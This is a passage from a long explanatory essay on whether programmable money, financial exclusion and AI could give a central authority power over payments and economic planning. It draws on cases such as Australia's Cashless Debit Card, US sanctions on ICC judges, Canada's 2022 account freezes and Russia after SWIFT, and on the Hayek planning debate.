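In 2016 Australia began restricting how some welfare recipients could spend their money, using an ordinary bank card called the Cashless Debit Card. Most people in the scheme received 80% of their benefits on the card and the rest in a normal account. The card worked almost anywhere that took Visa, but it could not be used to buy alcohol, gamble or withdraw cash. At first the scheme mainly blocked payments to whole businesses, such as liquor stores. For shops that sold both food and alcohol, the operator later introduced software that let the till identify restricted items, so that a payment for a bottle of wine could be blocked without a CBDC.

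The trials began in Ceduna in South Australia and the East Kimberley in Western Australia, where many of the participants were Indigenous. The government wanted to reduce drinking, drug use and gambling. The research firm ORIMA reported in 2017 that 41% of the participants who drank said they were drinking less. However, 32% of participants said the card had made their lives worse, and 23% said it had made them better. Participants may have told interviewers what they thought the government wanted to hear. In 2018 the Australian National Audit Office concluded that weak monitoring made it difficult to tell whether the card had reduced social harm.

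A later evaluation by the University of Adelaide found signs of less drinking but couldn't separate the card's effect from those of other policies. Some participants felt ashamed to use the card in shops. Others got round its restrictions by buying goods for people who paid them back in cash. In 2022 the auditors found that the responsible department still hadn't shown that the programme met its aims.

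The card ended as much for political reasons as because of this evidence. Labor promised to abolish it, won the election in May 2022 and passed the repeal that September, when more than 17,000 people were on the card. They could leave from October, and the scheme closed in March 2023. The government kept some restrictions on spending. In the Northern Territory and some other places, people moved to a different card that also refuses payments for alcohol and gambling.

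### Whether a CBDC would add a power that states lack

States can already order banks to block a named person's account, and Australia restricted what people bought with a normal debit card. A CBDC would have to do something beyond this to make the fear more likely to come true. The main differences are in where the rule is and whether it stays with the money:

| System | Where the rule is | Who can change it | What the next holder gets |
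|---|---|---|---|
| Fully programmable CBDC | In the money and its ledger | The central bank or government | Money that may still carry the rule |
| Digital euro, as Parliament proposes | In banks' checks on accounts and payments | EU lawmakers and, within the law, banks | Unrestricted money |
| Stablecoin with a freeze function | In the token's list of blocked addresses | The private issuer, sometimes under orders | Nothing, because frozen tokens can't move |
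| Cashless Debit Card | In the card account and the till | The government and the card operator | Unrestricted money |

A fully programmable CBDC would let a government keep a restriction in place after a sale, so that a shopkeeper who accepted food-only coins could also spend them only on food. A government can't easily do this with bank deposits. It could also change the rule for everyone at once by editing one ledger, without waiting for hundreds of banks to update their systems. That would save effort and leave far fewer people able to object to the order, delay it or leak it. This is the strongest part of stylman's argument that automation changes what a state can do.

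The designs that democracies have proposed leave out most of this. If banks hold the accounts and the law forbids restricted coins, a government that wants to exclude someone has to go through the banks, as it does now. Governments would even have less control over the digital euro's offline version than they have over card payments. The fear is more plausible for a state that wants restrictions and faces little opposition, although such a state can already impose most of them through commercial banks and payment apps.

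Premise 3 therefore holds for a large share of payments inside most countries, and it held before anyone launched a CBDC. Whether people can still use cash matters more than which institution issues the digital money. An Australian whose card was declined for a bottle of wine could still buy it with the fifth of her benefits paid into her normal account. If cash disappeared and the same rules covered every account, she would need someone else to buy it for her.

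## Cutting people, firms and countries off from payments

An Australian whose restricted card wouldn't buy wine could still pay in cash, or from a foreign bank account if she had one. Premise 4 holds only if a refusal applies across borders and leaves people no other way to pay. Governments and payment companies have tried to cut off international judges, Canadian protesters, video game makers and all of Russia, with very different results.

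### How a hub gives its host power

A Kenyan bank that wants to pay an Indian bank in dollars usually goes through New York. Both keep accounts with American banks, which move the dollars between them. Banks everywhere use New York this way, and each one that joins makes the hub more useful to the rest, so payments concentrate in a few hubs. Another hub is SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, which carries payment instructions between banks.

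*Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes two ways a state can use such a hub against others. It can collect information from the traffic (the "panopticon effect") and deny its adversaries access (the "chokepoint effect"). Threatening to cut off access can be enough, and *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2020), by the political scientist Daniel Drezner, defines the concept in terms of the bargaining advantage that a position in a network gives.

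After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States used SWIFT's data to find organisations that were funding terrorists, and in 2012 it joined Europe in pressing SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks, as Lawfare recounts. It needed Europe's help in 2012 because SWIFT is subject to Belgian and EU law. The United States can cut off access to dollar clearing on its own, because the New York banks that do the clearing are subject to American law.

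Foreign banks can be penalised for breaking US sanctions when their payments pass through the United States. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving dollars through New York on behalf of clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

### From a published list to a judge's credit card

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes, genocide and similar offences. In November 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed an order that lets his government, without a court's prior approval, put foreigners on its sanctions list for taking part in ICC cases against Americans or certain allies. By August 2026 the list included nine of the court's 18 judges and four current or former members of the prosecutor's office, according to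 the Associated Press' *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* (2026).

When the US government puts someone on a sanctions list, it publishes the name with identifying details, and banks load the list into their screening software. An American bank that finds a match must freeze the money. American companies, including Visa and Mastercard, must also stop serving the person wherever she lives, so a card from a Dutch bank can stop working in a Dutch supermarket.

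American law generally doesn't forbid a European bank from serving a listed judge in euros. But the order also lets the US government list anyone who provides services to a listed person, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026). A bank on the list would lose its access to dollars, so some banks refuse more than the law requires, which is known as over-compliance.

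| Who acted | Did US law require it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bank in the US | Yes | Judge Bossa lost the use of her account within 24 hours |
| American card and travel firms | Yes | Judge Prost's credit cards stopped working, and Expedia cancelled Judge Guillou's hotel in France |
| A bank in Slovenia | Apparently not | It closed Judge Hohler's account after decades |
| A bank in Georgia | Apparently not | It closed Judge Lordkipanidze's account and demanded full repayment of his loan |
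| The bank of a prosecutor's former wife | Apparently not | It froze her account after he sent her money for their children |

Most of these examples come from the Coalition for the ICC, a network of campaign groups that interviewed everyone listed under the order. The coalition wants the sanctions lifted, so it had a reason to choose the worst cases. But the judges have given similar accounts to news organisations. Nicolas Guillou told reporters that some banks automatically reject payments from people on the list (Corlin, 2026, *US sanctions turn International Criminal Court judge's daily life into a nightmare*).

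A bank can have a financial reason to close a judge's account even if it doesn't dislike her. Suppose it earns €300 a year from her account, and losing access to dollars would cost it €1 billion. If keeping her as a customer carries a one-in-a-million chance each year of losing that access, the expected annual loss is €1,000, more than three times what the bank earns from her.

This is the closest real case to the shopper whose payment a computer refuses. One government made the decision, and companies on several continents carried it out, including some outside its authority. AI was not necessary, because comparing a name with a list is old technology.

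The judges have gone on working. They can still pay cash in shops, use European companies that don't depend on American ones, and bank with the few institutions that will accept them. Guillou, who is 50, says he copes because he remembers life before the internet, but thinks the same sanctions would be a "civil death" for a 25-year-old who does everything online. Judge Ibáñez can't send money home to Peru, where international business runs on dollars. The Palestinian human rights groups on the list fared worse. They lost up to 60% of their funding within weeks, and YouTube deleted channels on which they had published evidence of crimes.

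### Europe's difficulty in protecting a court on its own soil

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. The sanctions cut it off from American financial services, technology companies and the dollar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026). A temporary licence lets companies keep dealing with the court until 7 April 2027, but doesn't cover individually sanctioned judges and officials. The US State Department says it may adjust the licence depending on whether the court's member states address American concerns, so the United States is using the threat of a cutoff to bargain, much as Drezner's definition suggests.

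The court had prepared for this by replacing Microsoft's software with open-source programs, ending its reliance on the dollar and American banks, and limiting its banking to a few institutions willing to process payments without American links, as UNN's *The ICC called on the European Commission to urgently determine its position* reports. Its registrar, Osvaldo Zavala Giler, pointed out that if the court can't make payments in euros within Europe, Europe doesn't fully control its finances.

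The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 can forbid European companies to obey particular foreign sanctions. On 4 December 2026 the EU's justice commissioner still wouldn't say whether the EU would use the statute to protect the ICC, although the Commission had published a notice encouraging companies to keep serving the court, according to Anews' *EU Comission prepares for all scenarios to protect ICC amid US sanctions* (2026). The law has a poor record. In 2018 the EU extended it to American sanctions on Iran, but large firms such as Total left Iran anyway because the American market mattered more to them.

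An account at a public bank might work better. Amnesty International's *EU* (2026), a joint appeal with the International Federation for Human Rights, urges the court to apply for an account at the European Central Bank, whose statute allows it to serve international organisations. The appeal also proposes that publicly owned banks with little American business serve the people on the list. These banks would have less to lose if they were cut off from dollars.

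Guillou, whom private companies have excluded, wants Europe to have its own payment tools, including the digital euro. He sees public digital money as protection against exclusion, whereas critics usually fear it as a way to exclude people. The judges aren't on the EU's own sanctions lists, so the draft law wouldn't shut them out. But the banks that opened the accounts could over-comply again unless the law obliged them to serve everyone.

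### The frozen accounts of Canadian protesters

Canada's government cut off some of its own citizens in 2022 without needing a foreign hub. For about three weeks early that year, protesters against Covid-19 restrictions filled the centre of Ottawa with trucks, and others blocked border crossings. On 14 February the government used the Emergencies Act for the first time since it was passed in 1988. It told banks to stop serving people involved in the banned protests and to report their property to the police or the intelligence service. The duty also applied to crowdfunding sites and cryptocurrency exchanges.

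The police gave the banks names, and the banks also had to look for customers who met the order's description. The banks froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million, including some held jointly by a protester and a spouse who hadn't protested. They had begun to release the accounts by the time the government ended the emergency on 23 February.

The people affected could still use cash, borrow from friends or accept bitcoin in wallets that no exchange controlled, and supporters handed out some bitcoin to truckers. These options helped for a week, but it would have been hard to keep paying a mortgage with them for a year.

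The legal dispute has far outlasted the freeze. An official inquiry concluded in early 2023 that the government had met the Emergencies Act's high standard. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court disagreed and found that freezing accounts had violated protesters' rights, according to JURIST's *Federal Court judge rules government lacked authority to invoke Emergencies Act* (2024). On 16 January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal (2026) upheld his ruling. It described the financial order as "ad hoc and fraught with confusion" and objected that banks had to disclose customers' property to the authorities without a warrant. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court of Appeal upholds finding of no emergency*, the order had in effect made the banks agents of the police.

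In October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal. The government argues that the lower courts judged its decision with hindsight, according to Global News' *Supreme Court to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies Act*.

The tools used here were a list, a telephone and a bank's customer database. If the police had also been able to match number plates and small donations to bank accounts automatically, which AI would make easier, they could have named many more people in the same week.

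### Games that were legal but couldn't be sold

Private companies can cut off a lawful business without a government order. In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, urged payment companies to act against sexual games on the online stores Steam and itch.io. 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games* reports that Steam, the largest store for PC games, then banned "certain kinds of adult content" and blamed payment processors and financial institutions. Steam removed hundreds of titles.

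Itch.io, a much smaller store used by students and independent developers, hid all its adult games from search while it checked them. GamingOnLinux's *Game store itch.io has deindexed adult content due to payment processor scrutiny* (2025) reports that the creators got no warning. A New York University teacher interviewed in 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* said that some of the hidden games had no sexual content but dealt with difficult subjects.

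It is hard to say who made the decision. A store normally takes card payments through a processor, such as Stripe or PayPal. The processor relies on a bank, which must follow the rules of card networks such as Visa and Mastercard. Mastercard denied responsibility, saying it only provides the network. But PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down* reports that Valve, which owns Steam, said the processors had cited a Mastercard rule about damage to Mastercard's brand. At itch.io, Stripe stopped accepting payments for adult content. A developer who wanted to appeal would have had trouble finding a company that admitted it could reverse the decision.

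The change affected buyers in every country where the stores did business, regardless of local law. The exclusion was still partial, because the developers kept their bank accounts and could sell the games elsewhere if they found a processor willing to handle the payments. People who already had a hidden game on itch.io could usually still download it, and the store began looking for other payment companies, according to GosuGamers' *Itch.io seeks alternative payment providers after adult content restrictions intensify*.

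People sorted the games using crude labels. Itch.io hid far too much because its small team couldn't examine every game quickly. An AI system that could play or read the games might have spared the harmless ones, but it could also have enforced a vague rule about brand damage against every title in the store.

### Russia after SWIFT

Russia is the largest economy that Western governments have tried to shut out of the financial system. In March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks. In June it added three more, including Sberbank, the country's largest bank. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and Visa and Mastercard suspended their business in Russia.

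Ordinary Russians could still buy groceries by card. After earlier sanctions in 2014, Russia had built its own system for processing domestic card payments, so even Visa and Mastercard cards issued by Russian banks kept working inside the country, though they stopped working abroad.

In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund forecast that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5% that year. It shrank by less than 2%, then grew in 2023 and 2024. Rising energy prices pushed Russia's export earnings to a record in 2022. India had bought very little Russian oil before the war, but by 2023 it was getting more than a third of its imported oil from Russia. Trade between Russia and China grew from about $147 billion in 2021 to about $240 billion in 2023.

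The yuan's share of payments for Russian exports also rose, from under 1% at the start of 2022 to about a third by the end of 2023. Some of these payments used CIPS, China's system for settling yuan payments between banks in different countries. Western goods still reached Russia through third countries. European exports to Kyrgyzstan, for instance, multiplied within two years to far more than its small economy would normally buy.

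Russia's growth figures understate the sanctions' effect, because military spending raised output without making Russian households correspondingly richer. Getting around the sanctions also cost Russia money. Buyers demanded large discounts on Russian oil, and in 2023 Russia's foreign minister admitted that the country had accumulated billions of Indian rupees it couldn't easily use.

The clearest evidence of the hub's remaining power came after December 2023, when the United States threatened to penalise foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Banks in China, Turkey and the Gulf became much more cautious, even about payments for ordinary goods. Payments took weeks or were sent back, and Russian companies paid middlemen to route them. This slowed Russia's trade but didn't stop it. Imports fell by about 8% in the second quarter of 2024, and the central bank partly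 blamed payment problems. The foreign banks had over-complied for the same reason as the Slovenian bank that closed Judge Hohler's account.

Crypto-assets helped some traders. In March 2025 the stablecoin issuer Tether froze about $28 million held by Garantex, a Russian exchange under sanctions, and the exchange shut down. A successor soon began serving its customers with a rouble-backed token that Tether couldn't freeze. In 2026 Russia adopted a new law on crypto-assets, which Central Banking describes as part of the country's search for ways to evade sanctions.

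Some of the gaps were deliberate. Europe left Gazprombank connected to SWIFT at first because it needed to pay for Russian gas. All EU members must also agree to keep the sanctions in force, which gives each of them a chance to demand exemptions. For years the EU had to renew the sanctions every six months. In June 2026 EU leaders reportedly agreed to renew them every twelve months instead, which would give members fewer such chances (Steptoe, *Sanctions Update*, 2026). The governments sanctioning Russia were divided and were protecting their own energy supply, so a more united group might have achieved more.

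Iran's experience suggests how much sanctions depend on the cooperation of large countries. Its oil exports roughly halved after the sanctions of 2012, when Europe stopped buying and major Asian customers cut their purchases. Exports fell even further after the United States imposed new sanctions in 2018, but later recovered because Chinese refineries bought the oil. Iran has a much smaller economy than Russia, but it still got around the sanctions once a large country was willing to trade with it.

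### Why a judge is easier to exclude than a country

A country cut off from payments has more ways around the restrictions than a person does. If it sells millions of barrels of oil a day, it can offer a discount, and some buyers will find a way to pay. Its government can also build a card network, sign agreements with other governments and order its own banks to cooperate. A judge who is cut off can do none of these things, even if many countries support her, and she has little to offer the companies that refuse her.

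Russia's experience is therefore little reason to think that individuals could get around exclusion, and the ICC case is poor evidence that anyone could exclude a large country. An excluded person's options depend mainly on whether a rival hub will accept them as a customer. Russian oil companies could be paid in yuan because Chinese buyers wanted the oil, but a French judge living in The Hague can't buy groceries through CIPS because it is a system for banks.

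The target's alternatives matter as well as size, because exclusion works best when most of them depend on the same hub. This is why a listing hurts a Peruvian judge more when she sends money home than when she shops in the Netherlands. The Canadian freeze worked so quickly for the same reason, since almost all of the protesters' money was in Canadian banks.

### Whether AI would close the leaks

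AI could help find hidden trade by doing what investigators already do, but faster. A model could compare the customs records of many countries and detect that Kyrgyzstan had imported far more machine parts than its factories could use. It could also read shipping documents, connect shell companies that share a director, and trace money through thousands of crypto addresses.

Better detection would matter most in places that quietly help others evade sanctions but still need dollars. A hypothetical bank in the Gulf earns €5 million a year from payments for Russian traders and would lose €300 million if the United States cut it off. With a 1% chance of being caught each year, its expected annual loss is €3 million, so it gains by continuing. If AI raised the chance to 5%, the expected loss would be €15 million and the bank would do better to stop. The United States could then change the behaviour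 of other banks by punishing only a few.

But Russia conducts much of its trade openly, including its oil sales to India and China. The United States hasn't stopped these sales because it would have to punish two of the world's largest economies and risk a jump in oil prices. An AI system that traced every barrel wouldn't make that choice easier.

AI also needs data, and a payment in yuan between a Russian and a Chinese bank may never appear in records American authorities can see. Sanctions have pushed trade into such channels, so a government with better software could end up with less data to analyse. Evaders would use AI too, for example to produce convincing invoices or to set up new companies faster than investigators could connect them.

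Better screening would help individuals whom banks turn away only because they share a name with someone on a list. It would not help the judges, whom the banks identified correctly. It could even hurt them by revealing the friends and relatives who pay for things on their behalf, which is one of the few workarounds that works for almost anyone.

### What heavier use does to the hub

Each cut-off gives others a reason to prepare for one. The ICC changed its software and its banks before the United States had put it on a sanctions list. According to Agence Europe's *ICC judge Nicolas Guillou warns of Europe's banking and digital sovereignty*, the EU commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis said that an upcoming meeting would cover the judges' access to financial services and ways to make Europe more self-reliant, particularly in payments and the digital euro. Farrell and Newman had already suggested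 that states might overuse these tools and that their targets might respond.

The alternatives are growing from a low base. CIPS handled about 175 trillion yuan (roughly $24 trillion) in 2024. CHIPS, the main private system for large dollar payments in New York, handles that much in under three weeks. Central Banking reports that mBridge, which settles payments between countries in central banks' own digital money, has expanded to Macau and Mongolia.

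The dollar's share of central banks' foreign reserves fell from about 70% around 2000 to under 60% by the mid-2020s. However, the dollar was still on one side of about 89% of currency trades in April 2025, more than three years after the sanctions on Russia began. Companies use the dollar because others do, which keeps them in the dollar payment system even when they dislike the United States.

A country can reduce the hub's power without breaking from it completely. It needs only enough alternative capacity to survive being cut off, as Russia did with its domestic cards. If more countries build that capacity, any single government will find it harder to cut someone off worldwide. The citizens of those countries may not be any freer, though. After Visa and Mastercard left, Russians came to depend on a card system owned by their own central bank, and a Russian whom the Kremlin wants to exclude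 now has fewer foreign companies to turn to.

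## Whether a centre could know enough to direct an economy

The United States could stop a judge's credit card without deciding what any Dutch shop should stock, but to direct an economy, a controller would have to make such decisions for every shop, farm and factory. Premise 5 holds that the centre could know enough to do this, and economists have argued about that for a century.

### Why Hayek thought planners would know too little

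The argument started as a dispute about socialism. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises claimed that mines and machines would have no real market prices if nobody owned them privately, so planners couldn't tell which use of them was worth most. In the 1930s Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could find workable prices by trial and error, raising them when goods ran short and cutting them when goods piled up.

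In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek asked how a central planning board would learn what it needed to know. He accepted that experts could gather scientific knowledge in one place. But much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship has an empty hold or which machine is standing idle. Statistics can't convey this knowledge to the board, because statisticians group together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter for the decision. Some of the knowledge is also tacit, meaning people can use it without being able to put it into words.

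Prices overcome much of this difficulty. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer because a source of supply has failed or someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, and manufacturers who don't know why tin is scarcer use less of it or switch to a substitute. To bring about the same changes, a planner would need to know about every user of tin and every alternative, and would have to revise the plan each time conditions changed. Hayek thought that constant small changes were the main problem, and that planning would be much easier in an economy where little changed.

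Computers revived the planners' hopes. Lange came to describe the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and thought a computer could solve the equations in under half a second, according to the Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, an essay against central planning. In 1962 the Soviet computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide network for running the economy, but the authorities balked at the cost. Acemoglu (2023), an economist at MIT, suggested that AI may have changed the debate even if Hayek was right in his time.

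### When a head office should own the cafés

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put their case for central control into a mathematical model. In its simplest version, a headquarters works with two managers, who each run a café. No contract can specify everything that matters, such as how hard a manager tries to learn her neighbourhood's tastes. Her effort therefore depends on what she could earn if negotiations with headquarters broke down, which depends on who owns the café. The best ownership arrangement creates the most value, given the effort everyone chooses to make under it.

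The coordination gain, λ, measures how much more a manager's extra effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés together. It is at least 1, and a value of 1.2 means the effort yields 20% more. Local autonomy, α, is the share, from 0 to 1, of the return on her effort that a manager could still get by running her café alone.

The model divides the profits using the Shapley value, a formula that pays each of the three parties what it adds when it arrives, averaged over all possible orders of arrival. A manager arrives last in a third of the orders, and her contribution is then the same whoever owns the cafés. In a sixth of the orders, she arrives when only headquarters is there. In the remaining half, she arrives before headquarters and can add only what she could earn alone.

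Suppose that her extra effort is worth 1 when she works with headquarters and a single café. If headquarters owns both cafés, the middle case is worth λ/6 to her, and the last case is worth nothing because she has no café. If she owns her café, the two cases are worth 1/6 + α/2. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if

λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which is the same as λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so above this threshold central ownership creates more value overall. With α at 0.5, coordination would have to make the manager's effort more than two and a half times as productive to pass the threshold. A manager who could earn nothing alone would do better under central ownership with any coordination gain. Central ownership can also create more value below the threshold, for instance if headquarters' own investment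 is especially valuable.

The result reverses if managers can't pass on their local knowledge. Even if headquarters owns both sets of ovens, the second set doesn't help it bargain with the first manager, because only the second manager knows how to use it profitably. The gain from coordination therefore doesn't affect the bargaining. Headquarters has the same incentive whoever owns the cafés, but a manager who doesn't own her café has a weaker one, because she has nothing to fall back on if bargaining fails. Local ownership is therefore better however large λ is, which is a mathematical version of Hayek's conclusion.

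Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI makes such knowledge transferable. It can turn old paperwork into searchable records, learn a skilled worker's habits from transcripts and find patterns nobody has noticed. Once, only a shopkeeper might have known that a customer always bought peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now see it in the till data. When the knowledge can be transferred, the first condition applies again.

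Headquarters must also be able to use what it receives. The extended model has N managers, and headquarters can process information about only K of their cafés. The condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With two cafés and no processing limit, this is the same as 1 + 3α. For 100 cafés, the coordination gain must exceed these values:

| Cafés headquarters can process | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
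|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 15.1 | 20.2 |
| 50 | 2 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.51 | 2.02 |

With α at 0.5, raising K from 10 to 100 cuts the threshold from about 15.1 to about 1.51. This condition is also sufficient but not necessary. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K greatly, because a model can read thousands of pages at once, while some estimates put conscious human reasoning at about 60 bits a second.

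The exact thresholds are less reliable than their direction. In the formula, a café that headquarters owns but can't process adds nothing when its manager bargains with headquarters alone. A real head office could let that manager run the café. If such cafés earned their ordinary return, the same calculation would give about 6.1 instead of 15.1. The model also assumes that coordinating two cafés multiplies the value of effort by as much as coordinating a hundred. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't estimate λ or α for any real business.

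A related model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) also predicts that better AI coordination gives firms a reason to grow. The effect is weaker where people still coordinate better than machines. As AI improves, firms replace some of those people with machines that are cheaper but worse at coordinating, which limits how large a firm can usefully become.

### Cookie recipes and satellite dishes

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from American retailing, and much of it predates modern AI. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make it. Walmart began linking its stores to its Arkansas headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central staff decided what each store would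 stock.

Large retailers have also taken over much of the market. Single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to about a third in 2007. The four largest retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across the private sector, the average share of an industry's four largest firms has risen by five to eight percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have tended to gain sales.

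These figures fit the model, but they would also fit other explanations, such as cheaper transport or weaker competition law. The trend also predates the wide use of generative AI. NBER's *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses* (2026) shows that the top 1% of American firms by sales increased their share of all sales from around 60% in the 1960s to about 80% by 2020.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede other limits besides communication delays and rare situations. A person on the spot may read a customer's face better than a machine can. Even an economy run entirely by AI might need separate decision-makers, because no contract between machines could foresee every event. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't expect centralisation to rise steadily, because local decisions may work better in turbulent periods. Competition law could also block centralisation where it would be efficient,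 and rules that let customers move their data could help new firms enter the market.

### Goldfarb's case for smaller firms

Goldfarb argues that the model's main assumption is backwards for many franchises, where headquarters holds the tacit knowledge, in marketing and supply chains, and a manual already sets out how to run a branch. If AI makes knowledge easy to transfer, a franchisee could learn what headquarters knows and leave. An independent restaurant could then forecast demand and manage its stock as well as a chain does. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can also move from the centre to the branches, but they think coordination still favours the centre when the branches depend heavily on each other.

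Goldfarb also expects AI to give individuals abilities that used to require a department. In one experiment, people working alone with AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it. Coordination can also improve without common ownership. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which provides software for online shops, supply payments and logistics to millions of sellers who still decide what to sell.

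All of this depends on many people having access to the technology, and Goldfarb thinks they will. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and by late 2024 about 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. He says competition between AI developers and the availability of open models will affect whether access stays this broad. He doesn't assume the result would be good, since the same tools could help people carry out cyberattacks or spread false information. He also doubts that a model of ownership inside a firm supports sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism. If it did, he says, his own argument would equally predict a new era of entrepreneurial capitalism.

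In the model, a franchisee who can manage without head office has a higher α, which makes central ownership harder to justify. But α can't go above 1, so for 100 cafés that headquarters can fully process, a coordination gain above 2.02 justifies central ownership however capable the managers become. Goldfarb's argument is therefore strongest where businesses gain little from being run together, as with restaurants, and weaker for something like an electricity grid.

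His platform example also shows that the two kinds of power can move in opposite directions, because a marketplace can leave production to millions of sellers and still decide who may sell there.

### AI use in large and small firms

Recent American data partly support both sides. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. According to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*, the share was about 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and below 20% among those with four or fewer. AI use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

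*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a special Census survey, reports that 18% of firms use AI and that these firms account for 32% of employment. Of the firms that use AI, 57% apply it in three or fewer business functions, such as sales. A firm that uses AI to write advertisements hasn't necessarily moved any decisions to its head office.

Large firms don't always use AI more intensively once they have it. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds that the top 5% of public companies by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's service for businesses, but that larger adopters used it less per employee. Evidence from China also supports Goldfarb. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compares small areas there before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Areas that already had a lot of AI activity gained about eight additional small firms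 a quarter, while fewer large firms started there.

Both patterns could be stages of the same process. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) presents a model in which firms must pay a fixed cost to adopt AI. Large firms that already use it gain market share at first. Once AI has spread widely enough, smaller adopters enter and concentration falls. The American data look like the early stage, but they can't show whether the later one will follow.

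### Knowledge that people create by trading

The economist Lynne Kiesling argues in *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* that some economic knowledge exists only when people face a real choice. This objection to planning would hold even if AI could collect everything that everyone knows. Kiesling couldn't say out of the blue what she would pay for a can of sparkling water, but she would find out by deciding whether to buy one at an airport with a free water fountain, or after a five-mile walk in the heat. She was replying to Acemoglu, who had wondered whether vastly better computers would have changed Hayek's mind. She thinks this misreads Hayek, whose point was that no one can enter other people's minds.

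The Cosmos Institute makes a similar argument about new products. Sony's market research found no demand for a portable cassette player that couldn't record. Its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979, and people discovered that they wanted one. By this argument, a planner with perfect records of what people wanted in 1978 would not have made the Walkman.

The AI developer Thinking Machines has also taken this side. According to a Wall Street Journal report that the blogger DBx (2026) quoted in July 2026, the company cited Hayek and argued that centralised intelligence faces the same problem as central planning.

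The objection is weaker against a centre that experiments. A large retailer can try two prices for sparkling water and see who buys, and AI would let it run many more such trials. But the trials work only if customers can refuse the product, and a planner who assigns goods to people never learns what they would have refused. A hierarchy can also innovate, as Sony did when its head, Akio Morita, overruled his colleagues to make the Walkman. If he had said no, Sony's rivals could still have built a portable player. If one headquarters ran the whole economy, nobody else could build a product it had rejected.

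### A planner that beat two simulated markets

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner with two markets in simulated economies, each with 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner estimates what people want, with an average error of about 3%, then calculates how much every sector must produce, including what other sectors will use.

For example, suppose making a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and mining a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel. To supply customers with 100 tonnes of steel, the economy must produce about 105 tonnes of steel and 53 of coal, because the mines use the other 5 tonnes of steel. The planner solves the same kind of problem for all 150 sectors.

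In the ordinary market, firms adjust their output and prices over ten rounds. A second market, called the "meta-market", has steadier prices and larger reserves. A scoring program then combines eleven kinds of failure, including unmet needs, inequality, poor quality and corruption, into a loss between 0 and 1, where lower is better.

| System | Mean loss, first 10 economies | Mean loss, 100 further economies |
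|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Meta-market | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary market | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The planner won in every economy, but Fernández Salguero warns that this doesn't establish that planning is better, because several design choices favour it:

- The program assigns firms to sectors at random, which left 61 of 150 sectors without a firm in a typical economy. New firms can't enter to fill the gaps, while the planner sets a target for every sector.
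- Only the planner uses the table of what each sector needs from the others.
- The planner has a special rule for supplying essential goods, which the scoring rewards, and the markets have no equivalent.
- The program fixes the planner's violations of people's rights at zero.
- Four of the five types of economy in the final test had already appeared in the first ten economies.

The scoring also counts all the steel produced as if customers received it, even the steel that the mines use. Most importantly for Hayek's argument, the planner starts with the production table, every sector's capacity and a summary of hidden local information, which is much of the knowledge Hayek said a planner could not get. The list of products also never changes, so nobody in the simulation can invent a new one such as the Walkman.

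The simulation suggests that arithmetic is no longer the main obstacle, as Fernández Salguero argues. A separate test ran the basic calculations for 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second, well within Lange's half second. A real economy has millions of products, and it changes while the computer is working, but the harder task is getting accurate data from people who may have reasons to lie.

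### From a larger firm to a directed economy

A company can plan its own business well partly because it doesn't own everything else. Walmart knows what a lorry costs because other firms also want lorries and bid for them. If one headquarters owned all the lorry makers and all their customers, nobody would be bidding, and the headquarters would face Mises's problem. The growth of large firms inside a market is therefore weak evidence that a single planner could replace the market.

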